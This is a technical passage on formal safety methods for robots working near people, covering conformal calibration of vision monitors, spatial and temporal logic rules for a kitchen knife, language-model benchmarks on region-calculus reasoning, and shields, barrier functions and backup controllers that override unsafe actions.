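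Conformal calibration uses a network's past errors to set a safety margin that holds with a stated probability. Suppose a network estimates the gap between a knife and a hand from images. An engineer records 99 runs in which other sensors measure the true gap, and notes how far the network overestimated it at one randomly chosen moment in each run. The engineer then takes the 90th smallest of the 99 errors, say 4 cm. The monitor subtracts 4 cm from every later estimate, so an estimated gap of 10 cm becomes a certified gap of at least 6 cm.

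If a new run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is at most 4 cm is therefore at least 90%. In general, for n runs and an allowed error rate α, the engineer takes the k-th smallest error, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The errors don't have to be Gaussian, but the conditions must stay the same, so a new camera position or type of glove can invalidate the margin. Low error rates also require many recorded runs, at least 999,999 for α = one in a million.

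The 90% applies to one random moment in a run. To cover every moment of a run at once, the engineer records the largest error in each run instead, which gives a much wider margin.

### Certified rules at a pedestrian crossing

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to past-time STL, with rules such as "the way ahead was clear throughout the last 16 steps".

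The study compared a rolling monitor with a semantic-basis monitor. The rolling monitor estimates seven safety quantities, such as the clearance ahead, for the current frame and stores the results. To certify 16 steps, it needs a margin that covers the worst error in any stored frame. The semantic-basis monitor directly estimates the smallest and largest value of each quantity over windows of five different lengths, which makes 70 outputs. These are harder to learn, but the calibration applies to the final value for the whole window, so errors from separate frames don't accumulate.

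In the main test, a simulated robot crossed a junction with three pedestrians while the monitor received small overhead images degraded by fog, noise and compression. Hoxha and colleagues used 5,000 runs for training, 1,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. The table covers the rule that the way ahead must stay clear, with a 90% guarantee at a randomly chosen moment.

| Steps back | Rolling: margin | Rolling: steps certified safe | Semantic basis: margin | Semantic basis: steps certified safe |
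|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 98.6% | 0.33 | 98.9% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 95.8% | 0.39 | 96.7% |
| 16 | 2.25 | 60.0% | 0.56 | 87.4% |

At 16 steps, the rolling monitor needed a margin four times as wide and left 40% of the steps uncertified. When the guarantee had to cover every moment of a run, both designs certified only about 36% of steps at that length. The way ahead was clear at essentially every step of the test, so these figures reflect how often the monitors withheld certification unnecessarily, not how often they missed a hazard.

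In a second test, Hoxha and colleagues rendered recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset as simple bird's-eye images, so the network did not have to interpret footage from a car's camera. Both monitors met their 90% guarantee, but a monitor can do so and still often be wrong about unsafe steps. For one safety-critical quantity, 96% of steps were safe. The semantic-basis monitor certified 85% of all steps as safe, and 98.5% of those certificates were correct, but it also certified 32% of the unsafe steps. The rolling monitor certified 10% of the unsafe steps.

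This is consistent with the guarantee, which counts all steps together. Unsafe steps are so rare that a monitor can be wrong about many of them and still be right more than 90% of the time overall. A kitchen monitor could meet the guarantee while failing in most of the runs where someone reaches for the blade. An engineer would need to calibrate on those runs separately, which requires enough recordings of them.

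An engineer chooses a set of basic conditions in advance, and the monitor can then use the same trained network for any rule that joins them with "and" and "or". Evaluating a new rule takes only minimum and maximum operations, so the network doesn't need retraining when the rules change.

### Rules without named relations

Some monitors compare camera images with reference images instead of estimating relations or distances. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines each predicate with reference images. A pretrained network turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar scenes. The predicate is true if the embedding of the current camera image is close enough to that of a reference image. The usual operators "always", "eventually" and "until" combine these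 predicates.

For example, an engineer supplies pictures of an object that the gripper has not grasped and requires the scene to keep resembling them, meaning that its distance from the pictures must stay below 0.409. Over four frames the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The fourth frame, when the gripper grasps the object, breaks the rule.

Kapoor and colleagues first tested the logic on a simulated car with an ordinary feedback controller. The F1 scores for reaching and avoiding places were between 0.80 and 0.85. On simulated arms, the score was 0.96 for a pick-and-place task, 0.90 for stacking blocks and only 0.59 for sorting them. The average across these three tasks was 0.82, slightly better than the best competing method's 0.79. On real recordings from DROID, a large collection of robot manipulation demonstrations, the monitor scored 0.81 and identified the correct order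 of phases in four of five episodes. A vision-language model scored 0.39 on the same recordings, but it was a small model from 2024, so its score is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

They also used conformal calibration to choose thresholds that miss fewer events. For reaching a goal, this raised the share of events detected from 83% to 93% but lowered the share of detections that were correct from 87% to 79%. Looser thresholds suit a rule such as "never near the hand", where a missed detection is the dangerous error, but they make monitoring "always inside the tray" less safe, because the monitor is more likely to accept a knife that has already left the tray.

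Without a stated geometric meaning, a predicate loses most of what a qualitative calculus provides. A distance of 0.4 between embeddings doesn't correspond to a physical distance, and it may change with the lighting or the colour of the chopping board. The predicates also have no composition table, so an engineer can't infer anything about the knife and the hand from "the scene resembles a knife outside the zone" and "the scene resembles a hand inside the zone". An engineer can still prove that two predicates never hold together if their reference embeddings are far enough apart, but this doesn't prove that the physical situations exclude each other. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people can't yet fully interpret the predicates, and that the method fails when the encoder doesn't separate the relevant situations. In the one DROID episode that was ordered wrongly, the encoder produced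 similar embeddings for different phases.

### Readability, guarantees and cost

| | Scene graphs | Calibrated past-time STL | Embedding Temporal Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | named objects and relations | named quantities with thresholds | reference images and an abstract distance |
| Guarantee | exact if the graph is correct | chosen coverage under unchanged conditions | chosen detection rate for single predicates under unchanged conditions |
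| Main source of error | missed objects, wrong lanes, lost tracks | rare situations and changed conditions | situations that the encoder doesn't separate |
| Data needed | a trained detector and tracker | runs with measured true values | reference images and labelled runs |
| Cost while running | grows with the number of objects | one network pass per frame | one network pass per frame |

For a rule about a knife and a hand, the scene graph is the easiest to inspect after a false alarm, because an engineer can find the incorrect edge in the graph. Calibrated STL is better if the rule depends on a distance and if recordings with true measurements are available. Embedding Temporal Logic suits conditions that are easy to photograph but hard to define, such as a badly folded cloth.

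None of the three approaches uses a composition table or checks the relations for consistency. SceneFlow comes closest, because its queries can follow a chain of edges. For example, if a car is in a lane, the lane is in a road and the road is in an intersection, a query can find that the car is at the intersection. This is composition for only one relation, and it is written into the query by hand. The calibrated STL monitor and Embedding Temporal Logic evaluate each condition separately and combine only the results.

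A consistency check would be useful with learned relations. One question format that Toledo and colleagues tried uses a separate yes-or-no question for each of an object's six relations, so the vision-language model could place the same car both within 25 metres and 25 to 40 metres away. A simple check would expose this error because only one distance band can be correct, just as only one base relation can hold between two regions.

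Calibration could also strengthen conclusions reached by composition. Adding up the error rates of separate facts quickly weakens the guarantee on a conclusion, as in the earlier example of ten facts at 99%. Hoxha and colleagues prove that a single calibration can make all the network's bounds hold simultaneously with 90% probability. If the bounds covered the distances between every pair of regions, any relation that algebraic closure derived from them would also hold with at least 90% probability, however many steps the derivation took. None of these studies has tested this.

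## How are the constraints written, and which mistakes can be caught before the robot runs?

A monitor checks whatever rules someone gives it, including wrong ones. Engineers write most rules by hand, but a program can also infer them from examples of people doing a task, and a language model can translate them from ordinary sentences. Each method produces its own kinds of mistakes. If the rules are in a decidable language, a program can find some of these mistakes before the robot moves.

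### Rules written by experts

Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, ran an online survey in which people who knew temporal logic turned English requirements into formulas. One requirement was that a vehicle's speed should exceed 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and then stay above 100 for 20 seconds. A respondent with a background in formal logic wrote:

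eventually within 30 seconds (if speed > 100, then always for the next 20 seconds speed > 100)

Every vehicle satisfies this formula, even a parked one. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, so the conditional is true. If the speed is above 100 throughout, it stays above 100 for the 20 seconds after the start, so the conditional is true at the start. The correct formula uses "and" instead of "if ... then".

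In the kitchen, the same mistake would turn "get the knife clear of the zone within 30 seconds and keep it clear for 20" into a rule that the robot satisfies even if it leaves the knife in the zone.

### Rules inferred from demonstrations

*Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (Cuellar, Siu and Shah, 2025) extends the region connection calculus so that a robot can learn how people arrange objects. Its language, PARCC (positionally-augmented RCC), keeps only two relations, EC for objects that touch and DR for objects whose interiors don't overlap, and adds a compass direction to each. These relations apply to whole classes of objects, so DR_E(apples, cans) means that every apple lies east of every can. An EC rule requires only that each object in the first class touch at least one object in the second on the stated side. Formulas combine these class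 relations with "and", "or" and "not".

The inference has two steps. A search first lists every "or" combination, up to a chosen length, that all the demonstrations satisfy. The program then estimates how likely the demonstrations were to satisfy each candidate by accident. It scatters the same objects at random, measures the fraction f of objects in the relevant class that satisfy the candidate, and computes

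P = product, over all demonstrated objects in that class, of max(0.01, f)

A candidate becomes a rule if P is below 0.05. With eight demonstrations of three objects each, a pattern that 80% of randomly placed objects satisfy has P = 0.8²⁴, or about 0.005, so the program keeps it. At 90%, P is about 0.08, so the program drops it.

This test suits packing better than safety, because a safety specification needs prohibitions on rare events, and the method learns those most slowly. If a randomly placed knife would touch the hand only 1% of the time, the program would need 299 demonstrated knife placements before it stopped attributing the lack of contact to chance.

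In the study, 35 people looked at eight arrangements of coloured objects in a box. The arrangements all followed 12 hidden rules. Each person made eight arrangements with the same patterns, described the patterns in plain language, and then learned PARCC and wrote the patterns as a formula. The table gives the share of participants whose answers contained each kind of rule.

| Rules | Inferred from demonstrations | Written in PARCC | Plain language |
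|---|---|---|---|
| one colour lies north or east of another | 100% | 80–86% | 94% |
| each object touches another of its colour | 100% | 20% | 83% |
| each object sits in a corner formed by walls or other objects | 88–91% | 6–9% | 63% |
| objects stay inside the box | 74–88% | 0–3% | 3% |

The last row matters most for safety. Nearly everyone kept the objects in the box, but at most one person in 35 wrote down any given rule requiring it, presumably because it seemed too obvious to mention.

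A computer also generated one arrangement from each person's inferred rules and one from the formula the person had written. Participants agreed that the arrangement from the inferred rules matched their patterns (p = 5.1 × 10⁻⁸) and disagreed that the one from their own formula did (p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁷). These results show that the method recovers intended rules, but the percentages don't include unintended rules it adds. With about 49,000 candidates per person and a 5% cutoff, some could pass by coincidence.

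The search took 4.5 seconds on average, though Cuellar and colleagues warn that it may become intractable with many classes. PARCC also handles only flat, upright rectangles and has no temporal operators, so it can describe where a knife should end up but not how it should get there.

### How well do language models reason with the calculi?

Cohn and Blackwell (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?*, asked six models for the 49 RCC-8 compositions that don't involve EQ, 30 times each. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave a completely correct answer 34.9% of the time. With credit for partly correct answers, it scored 0.69, compared with about 0.31 for guessing. Its score fell to 0.58 when invented words replaced the relation names, which suggests it relied partly on remembered text about RCC-8.

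The 2026 benchmark *QSTRBench* has 1,806 questions on converses, compositions and conceptual neighbours in nine calculi, and an answer counts only if it is exactly right. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort did best overall of the 32 models tested, with results averaged over three runs.

| Questions | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| all nine calculi | GPT-5.2, high effort | 92% |
| Allen's interval algebra | GPT-5.2, high effort | 99% |
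| RCC-8 | GPT-5 | 94% |
| RCC-22, which also describes concave regions | GPT-5.2, high effort | 78% |

GPT-5 made 14 mistakes on RCC-8, 13 of them about conceptual neighbours. It got one of 192 compositions wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released two years before GPT-5.2, scored 6% on the whole benchmark. Models newer than GPT-5.2 have probably improved further.

These scores matter less for writing safety rules than they seem to. Cohn and Blackwell point out that an ordinary solver such as GQR would answer every question in the benchmark correctly if the problem were already in symbols. A robot can therefore leave composition to the solver and use the language model to translate the problem into symbols. The benchmark doesn't test that translation, because its questions already name and define the relations.

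### Translating an instruction

"Keep the knife away from my hand" could become G DC H, G {DC, EC} H or G {DC, EC} Z. All three are well-formed, and a model that can reproduce the whole composition table can still output the wrong one.

In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) separate an instruction's logical structure from its grounding, which here means matching each phrase to a condition in the robot's world. For example, "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" has to become deliver(bench, loading_dock). They found that existing systems handled the structure accurately but struggled with the matching, which earlier tests had mostly left out. Their search-and-rescue examples deliberately use "avoid" as the name of an action, because translators often turn that word into "always not".

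The chance of at least one mistranslation also grows with the number of rules. If a model translates each rule correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it translates a set of ten rules without error about 60% of the time. This problem affects any safeguard that has a language model write its formulas, such as RoboGuard.

One remedy is to give the model less freedom. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) translate natural language into LTL through questions with pre-defined answers, which a classifier can handle on a robot with limited computing power. The method also worked on unseen propositions and temporal patterns. Nobody appears to have tried this approach with RCC-8, but it would suit the calculus, since eight yes-or-no questions ("may they touch?", "may they partly overlap?") pick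 out any of its 256 relations.

### A rule set that contradicts itself

Suppose F is the space filled by a strawberry, and three people each contribute a rule:

1. always (G {DC, EC} Z): the knife never overlaps the protective zone.
2. always (if the person holds the strawberry, then F {TPP, NTPP} Z): the zone covers whatever the person is holding.
3. eventually (the person holds the strawberry and G PO F): the robot cuts the strawberry while the person steadies it.

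Rule 3 requires a moment at which the person holds the strawberry and the knife partly overlaps it. By rule 2, the strawberry is inside the zone at that moment, so the zone stands in TPPi or NTPPi to the strawberry. Rule 1 leaves DC or EC between knife and zone. Composition then gives:

| Knife to zone | Zone to strawberry | Knife to strawberry |
|---|---|---|
| DC | TPPi or NTPPi | DC |
| EC | TPPi | DC or EC |
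| EC | NTPPi | DC |

The knife can at most touch the strawberry, but rule 3 requires them to partially overlap (PO), so no relation is left in the entry for the pair. Someone has to drop a rule, most likely rule 3.

Any two of these rules are compatible, so reviewing them in pairs would not expose the conflict. A program that treats the relations as unrelated propositions would also miss it, as in the handover example. Dokhanchi and colleagues met a simpler version of this problem with "speed > 100" and "speed > 80", where the first implies the second, and replaced such conditions with ranges that don't overlap. The strawberry conflict involves three pairs of regions, so the solver needs the composition table to find it.

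### Rules that add nothing

This rule looks like protection for the hand:

always (if G DC Z and H NTPP Z, then G DC H)

But a knife that is clear of the zone is always clear of a hand inside it, so the rule holds in every possible run and doesn't constrain the robot.

Another rule may restrict the robot but add nothing to the rules already written. If the specification already contains "always (G {DC, EC} Z)" and "always (H NTPP Z)", then "always (G DC H)" follows from them. *On Redundant Topological Constraints* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2014) gives a general test for this. A program replaces the suspect constraint with each base relation it forbids, one at a time, and runs algebraic closure. DC forbids seven base relations, so the constraint in this example is redundant if all seven replacements lead to a contradiction.

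An engineer shouldn't automatically delete the redundant rule, though, because it is redundant only while the hand is actually inside the zone. If the body tracker draws the zone in the wrong place, a direct check of knife against hand may be the only one that still detects contact. Redundant rules also can't always be deleted together. If a specification forces two zones to be equal and applies the same constraint to both, each constraint makes the other redundant, but deleting both would remove the protection.

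Redundancy is more useful as a sign of misunderstanding. Suppose one engineer writes "always (G {DC, EC} Z)" and another writes "always (if G overlaps Z, then within 2 seconds G DC Z)". The first rule forbids the overlap that would trigger the second, so the two-second allowance never applies. The engineers evidently disagree about whether brief intrusions are acceptable.

A simulation run can also satisfy a rule without testing it. If the knife never enters the zone, the two-second rule holds, but the run shows nothing about how the learned controller withdraws the knife. Dokhanchi and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds such runs, so that engineers don't count them as evidence.

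### What the checks cost

The amount of computation depends on how the rules use time. If every rule has the form "always" followed by one RCC-8 constraint, an arrangement that satisfies them all can persist forever, so one consistency check is enough. Each "eventually" rule adds another check, because it can be satisfied at a different moment from the others. The strawberry conflict takes a single check because rule 3 already establishes that the person is holding the strawberry. In general, though, conditions leave choices open, so the program needs a full temporal satisfiability test.

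| Rules | Test | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| "always" or "eventually" with plain constraints from one tractable subset | algebraic closure | polynomial |
| whether other such "always" rules imply one of them | up to seven closures | polynomial |
| the same two tests with any RCC-8 relations | search | NP-complete for consistency, co-NP-complete for redundancy |
| conditions and nested "always" and "eventually" | temporal satisfiability | NP-complete |
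| "next" or "until" as well | temporal satisfiability | PSPACE-complete |

Gabelaia and colleagues proved the NP-complete result for rules that compare regions only within a single moment, as well as the ST0 result in the last row. Deadlines in seconds need a solver for timed logic. Dokhanchi and colleagues found that their checks on timed formulas were hard in theory but manageable in practice, because the formulas people write are short. All these tests can also run overnight, whereas a monitor has to keep up with the robot.

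A specification can pass the consistency checks even if no controller can obey it. Satisfiability requires only one run that obeys the rules, and in that run the person may happen to act in a way that lets the robot comply.

### Missing and misread rules

These tests compare rules only with one another, so they can't catch a rule that fails to express what its author meant. For example, the rule G {DC, EC} H passes because it is consistent and a robot can break it. But it allows the blade to rest on someone's skin, which is a mistake if the author wanted no contact at all.

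The direction subscripts in PARCC's notation are easy to misread. In DR_E(apples, cans), the apples are east of the cans. In EC_E(apples, apples), as Cuellar and colleagues use it, each apple has a neighbour to *its* east. An engineer who read both subscripts the same way would write a rule with east and west reversed, and a consistency check would often miss the mistake because the reversed rule is often just as consistent as the intended one.

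Examples can expose some of these errors. The benchmark by English and colleagues pairs each formula with one run that satisfies it and one that violates it. A rule-writing tool could likewise draw an arrangement that a new rule permits, and a picture of a blade against a finger would probably make the rule's author reconsider. But these pictures would contain only the objects that the rules mention, so they would leave out the person's other hand if nobody had written a rule about it.

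## Can a qualitative specification be used to override unsafe actions?

A qualitative rule can define what an override should prevent, but not when the override must act. It must act while the arm can still avoid the violation, and the latest time it can do so depends on speeds and braking distances, which RCC-8 doesn't represent.

### How a shield works

Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed the shield in 2015. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted it to learned controllers in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They build the shield from two automata before the robot runs. One checks each run against the safety specification and enters an error state if the run violates it. The other, called the abstraction, is a coarse finite model of how the surroundings may respond to each action. The abstraction must include every response that actually happens, though it may also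 include some that never do.

Together the automata form a game. In each turn, the environment chooses an observation and then the controller chooses an action. The controller loses if the specification reaches its error state. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can avoid this forever. To find it, a program starts with the set of all safe states and removes any state where, for some observation, every action leads outside the set. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The shield then permits an action only if the next state is in the winning region.

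Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank. Water can flow in at two litres a second, and once the valve opens it must stay open for three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though the tank is not yet overflowing.

A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the policy's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls these designs pre-shields and post-shields. A post-shield works with a policy whose weights are already fixed. If the policy ranks several actions, the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one.

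In one test, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. Without a shield, it was still hitting walls at the end of training, while with one it never crashed and learned faster. In a grid world, a shielded learner reached the maximum reward, while large penalties for unsafe actions kept an unshielded learner below it. Each of these shields took about two seconds to compute.

The guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. If it behaves in any other way, the controller wins the game by definition, so the shield may permit any action. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach.

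### A game played on relations

In the simplest kitchen game, the state is the relation between the knife G and the zone Z. The rule is "always (G {DC, EC} Z)". The zone stands still, and the controller can advance, hold or retreat. The continuity constraints allow DC to change only to EC, and EC only to DC or PO.

| Relation now | Advance | Hold | Retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC | DC or EC | DC | DC |
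| EC | PO | EC | DC |
| PO | already lost | already lost | already lost |

The winning region is {DC, EC}, and the shield blocks only one move, advancing from EC.

This shield fails on a real arm. In the separation example, an arm moving at 1 m/s covered 10 cm before it reacted and another 20 cm while braking. If the blade is 20 cm from the zone and approaching at that speed, the relation is DC and the shield permits every action, yet the blade will end up at least 10 cm inside the zone. If the shield intervenes only when the relation becomes EC, the blade will go 30 cm in.

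The table is wrong because it assumes that "hold" stops the arm at once. A conservative table has to allow for an arm that is already moving fast. Every action from EC might then lead to PO, so the program removes EC from the winning region. Every action from DC might lead to EC, so it removes DC as well. The winning region is now empty, so no shield exists. The engineer therefore can't build a protective shield from relations alone.

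Allowing a small probability of violation doesn't solve this. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds shields from a finite abstraction of a model whose probabilities are uncertain. It proves that the shield always permits at least one action, and that any policy following the shield keeps the probability of violation within a chosen limit. But if the abstraction contains only the relation, the limit must also hold for the fastest knife at the smallest distance, because that knife is also DC.

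The game becomes useful once its states include speed and a larger zone. Suppose the engineer extends Z by 40 cm and requires an arm at full speed to brake as soon as the knife touches or overlaps the extension. The arm needs 30 cm to stop, and the other 10 cm covers the distance it can travel between two observations at 10 frames a second. *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control* (DeCastro, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) uses the same kind of margin. It enlarges the regions a robot must avoid, and shrinks those it must stay in, by at least the robot's maximum speed times the sampling interval. A smaller extension can apply at lower speeds, as with the nested separation zones.

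### Consistent rules that no robot can follow

A specification is consistent if some run satisfies it. It is realizable if the controller can satisfy it whatever the environment does, choosing each action without knowing what comes next. An early-verdict monitor checks only consistency, so it may output "not yet known" even when the robot can no longer ensure that the rules hold.

Two kitchen rules show the difference:

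1. always (G in W): the knife stays in the work area.
2. always (G {DC, EC} Z): the knife never overlaps the protective zone.

These rules are consistent, because the person can keep away from the work area. But if the person leans over the board until the zone Z covers all of W, then the knife, which is in W, is also in Z by composition. A faster arm or a better policy would not help, so the rules are unrealizable unless something limits where the person can go.

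Realizability also depends on the robot's dynamics. DeCastro and colleagues describe a robot that must visit two rooms and avoid the door between them when it is closed. If the model records only which regions are adjacent, a controller exists. But a robot with inertia may fail, because it can't always stop before the door closes. Their program generates extra assumptions that make the task realizable, for example that the door doesn't close when the robot is within a metre of it.

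The specification then has the form "if the environment keeps to the assumptions, the robot keeps to the rules". If an assumption fails, the specification no longer constrains the robot. An engineer can ensure that a motorised door meets its assumption, but not that a person leaning over a chopping board does.

### Turning numbers into true-or-false choices

Early shields accepted only true-or-false propositions, so engineers had to divide distances and speeds into ranges by hand. LTL modulo theories allows numerical constraints inside temporal formulas. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) translates such a specification into ordinary LTL, which existing game solvers can handle.

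A small example with whole numbers shows how the translation works. At each step the environment chooses x and the controller replies with y, under two rules:

- If x < 2, then y > 1 at the next step.
- If x ≥ 2, then y ≤ x at this step.

If the translation replaced each constraint with an independent proposition, the controller could choose combinations of truth values that are impossible. For example, when x is 1, it could make both "y > 1" and "y ≤ x" true, although no value of y satisfies both. The translation therefore groups the values of x by which combinations of truth values the controller can achieve by choosing y.

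| x | Possible answers to "y > 1" and "y ≤ x" |
|---|---|
| below 1 | yes and no; no and yes; no and no |
| 1 | yes and no; no and yes |
| 2 or more | yes and yes; yes and no; no and yes |

The infinite choice of numbers is now a finite game, which the controller wins by always replying 2. While the robot runs, the shield finds the group that x belongs to and checks whether the policy's y gives a permitted combination. If not, the shield replaces y with a number that does, and it can choose the one closest to the policy's. Suppose x was 1 at the last step and is now 2. If the policy proposes 3, the shield replaces it with 2, the only number that satisfies both rules.

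The translation needs a theory in which a program can decide any statement of the form "there are values such that, for all other values, ...". Linear arithmetic over whole numbers and nonlinear arithmetic over real numbers both qualify. On 13 specifications from earlier work, computing the final output took 0.16 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.56 milliseconds for the older method. Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez (2024), in *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis*, go further and compute the reply functions in advance, because a controller that calls a general solver at every step might not get an answer in time, and might get different answers to the same question.

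### Why comparing steps is harder

The most natural way to describe motion is "the position equals the previous position plus the previous movement". This compares values from different steps, which lets the rules encode counters, so realizability, like early-verdict monitoring, becomes undecidable in general. *Realizability Problem for Constraint LTL* (Bhaskar, 2022) proves undecidability even without addition, for whole numbers with only order and equality.

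Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identify a decidable class they call the anticipation fragment. They divide the positions into finitely many regions and write "if position plus movement lies in region r, then the next position is in r". This works when the current values fully determine the next ones and the rules test each next value separately, as in "v < 10", rather than comparing two next values.

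A person's hand doesn't fit this kind of model, because the current values don't determine where it will go. The shield could treat the hand's position as a free input, but the hand could then jump across the kitchen in one step of the model. A limit such as "the hand moves at most 16 cm between frames" would prevent this, but it again compares values from different steps. An engineer could instead divide the room into cells and write "a hand in this cell will next be in this cell or a neighbouring one". RCC-8's continuity constraints have exactly this form, with spatial relations in place of cells.

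### Experiments with continuous shields

Kim and colleagues tested their shield on a simulated robot that had to reach a target using laser distance readings and no map. One rule forbids turning right when any reading is below a precomputed threshold. Another limits forward motion to the free distance ahead. The "full shield" also forbids repeating recent actions in the same place and chooses a turn close to the policy's. Each figure in the table averages 500 runs.

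| Policy | No shield: collisions / success | Collision rules only | Full shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 3% / 87% | 0% / 87% | 0% / 92% |
| partly trained | 4% / 85% | 0% / 85% | 0% / 87% |
| trained, but without its laser readings | 78% / 22% | 0% / 40% | 1% / 69% |

With the collision rules alone, many runs that would have ended in a crash timed out instead as the robot moved back and forth. Forbidding repetition let it escape. The remaining 1% of collisions involved obstacles that the laser beams missed, so the proof held only for what the sensors could detect. Training with an explicit safety constraint but no shield left collision rates of 5% to 9%.

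In a second test, four simulated agents had to cross a space without coming too close to each other. Violations fell from 35–49% to zero, and success rose from 53–66% to at least 93%.

The realizability check also proved that one version of the rule against repetition could leave the shield without a safe action, although this never happened in 500 test episodes. The check can be too strict because it includes situations that a shielded robot would never reach. Speed is also an open problem. Kim and colleagues don't count the method as real-time, even though the shield gives its optimiser a time limit and falls back on any safe action if the time runs out.

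### Explaining why no shield exists

*Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) describes how to show an engineer why a specification is unrealizable. The method searches for a short sequence of environment moves that defeats every reply by the controller. If the rule in the number game requires y < x instead of y ≤ x, the environment wins by playing 1 and then 2, because the controller would need a whole number strictly between 1 and 2.

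The method copies the rules for a fixed number of steps and uses a solver to check whether the environment has moves that break them whatever the controller does. Some explanations are fixed sequences of moves, like this one, while others depend on the controller's earlier responses. In tests on industrial specifications, searching 100 steps for a fixed sequence took 8 to 14 seconds after a few seconds of preparation. Searching only 10 steps for a strategy that reacts to the controller took between 341 and more than 5,000 seconds. These times are acceptable before deployment.

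One example is a simulated drone that must avoid certain areas. It can move itself by at most 0.5 units per step, while the wind can push it by 0.6. A steady wind therefore carries it into a forbidden area even if it flies against the wind at full power.

The kitchen has the same problem. If a person walks towards the knife at 1.6 m/s and the arm can retreat at only 1 m/s, the gap shrinks by 60 cm every second. No shield can enforce "the knife never overlaps the zone" against that person. A weaker rule is realizable as long as the person moves no faster than the engineer assumed:

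always (if G overlaps Z, then the arm is at rest)

The ISO separation distance serves this purpose. It doesn't prevent someone from walking into a stationary blade.

### Could RCC-8 replace the arithmetic?

None of these shields uses RCC-8, so we have to infer the answer. RCC-8 could replace arithmetic in a shield's rules, but not in its model of motion.

RCC-8 has the clear advantage that a pair of regions has only eight possible relations, so a game over the relations among a fixed set of regions is finite and a program can always solve it. The composition table could supply the translation's lists of possible replies instead of an arithmetic solver.

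But the composition table can make those lists too long. Suppose a tool must touch the edge of a tray from inside without touching the tray's lining. The table allows this because a short strip of lining leaves part of the edge free. If the lining covers the whole edge, though, no tool can do it. A shield that uses the table might therefore permit an action that leads to a violation, because the reply needed to prevent it isn't available.

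The same example limits where Bhaskar's theorem applies. He proves that realizability is decidable, even for rules that compare different steps, when partial arrangements can always be completed. Ordinary regions lack this property, since the lined tray can't be completed with the required tool. Gabelaia and colleagues avoided this problem for satisfiability by choosing suitable spatial models. In a game, however, the environment chooses the lining, so a result about more convenient regions may not apply.

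Converting the shield's output into a motor command always requires geometry. The shield may output that the knife should be EC to the zone, but the motors require a position and a speed.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function works directly with distances and speeds. Aaron Ames and colleagues developed the modern form in the 2010s. An engineer chooses a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive in the states the robot may occupy. A filter then permits a motor command only if

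dh/dt ≥ −α h

for some constant α > 0. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. At h = 0 it may not fall at all, so a run that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps it there. Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's.

Suppose the knife is a distance d from a stationary zone, and the filter sets the approach speed u directly. The distance shrinks at rate u, so with h = d the condition becomes u ≤ αd. If α is 2 per second, the knife may approach at up to 0.8 m/s from 40 cm away and up to 0.2 m/s from 10 cm.

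A real arm can't change speed instantly. If it moves at speed v and brakes at no more than b, a better choice subtracts the braking distance:

h = d − v²/(2b)

For v > 0, the condition then limits the acceleration a towards the zone to

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With b = 2.5 m/s², α = 2 per second and a speed of 1 m/s, the limits are as follows.

| Gap | h | Highest permitted acceleration | RCC-8 relation |
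|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 m | 0.50 m | 0 | DC |
| 0.50 m | 0.30 m | −1.0 m/s² | DC |
| 0.20 m | 0 | −2.5 m/s², full braking | DC |

The filter starts braking gently half a metre or more away, while the relation stays DC. These figures exclude the arm's reaction time.

The guarantee requires that every state with h ≥ 0 have at least one permitted command, which is the continuous counterpart of realizability. The simple choice h = d does not meet this requirement for an arm with limited brakes. When the arm is one centimetre from the zone and approaching it at 1 m/s, h is still positive, but no braking command can meet the condition. A moving person causes the same problem as in the game, because the gap can shrink while the arm stands still. The filter by Parma and colleagues, which embeds the ISO separation rule, therefore has to predict human motion.

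### Switching to a backup controller

Another approach keeps a simple, verified backup controller ready to take over. Lui Sha described this in 2001 as the Simplex architecture. Before the learned policy takes each action, a program checks whether the backup could still keep the robot safe afterwards. If not, the backup takes over immediately.

Suppose the zone stands still and the arm moves toward it at 1 m/s, with a new decision ten times a second, so each step covers 10 cm. The backup brakes at once and needs 20 cm to stop the arm. At a gap of 35 cm, another step would leave 25 cm, so the program permits it. At 25 cm, another step would leave only 15 cm, so the backup brakes and the knife stops 5 cm from the zone.

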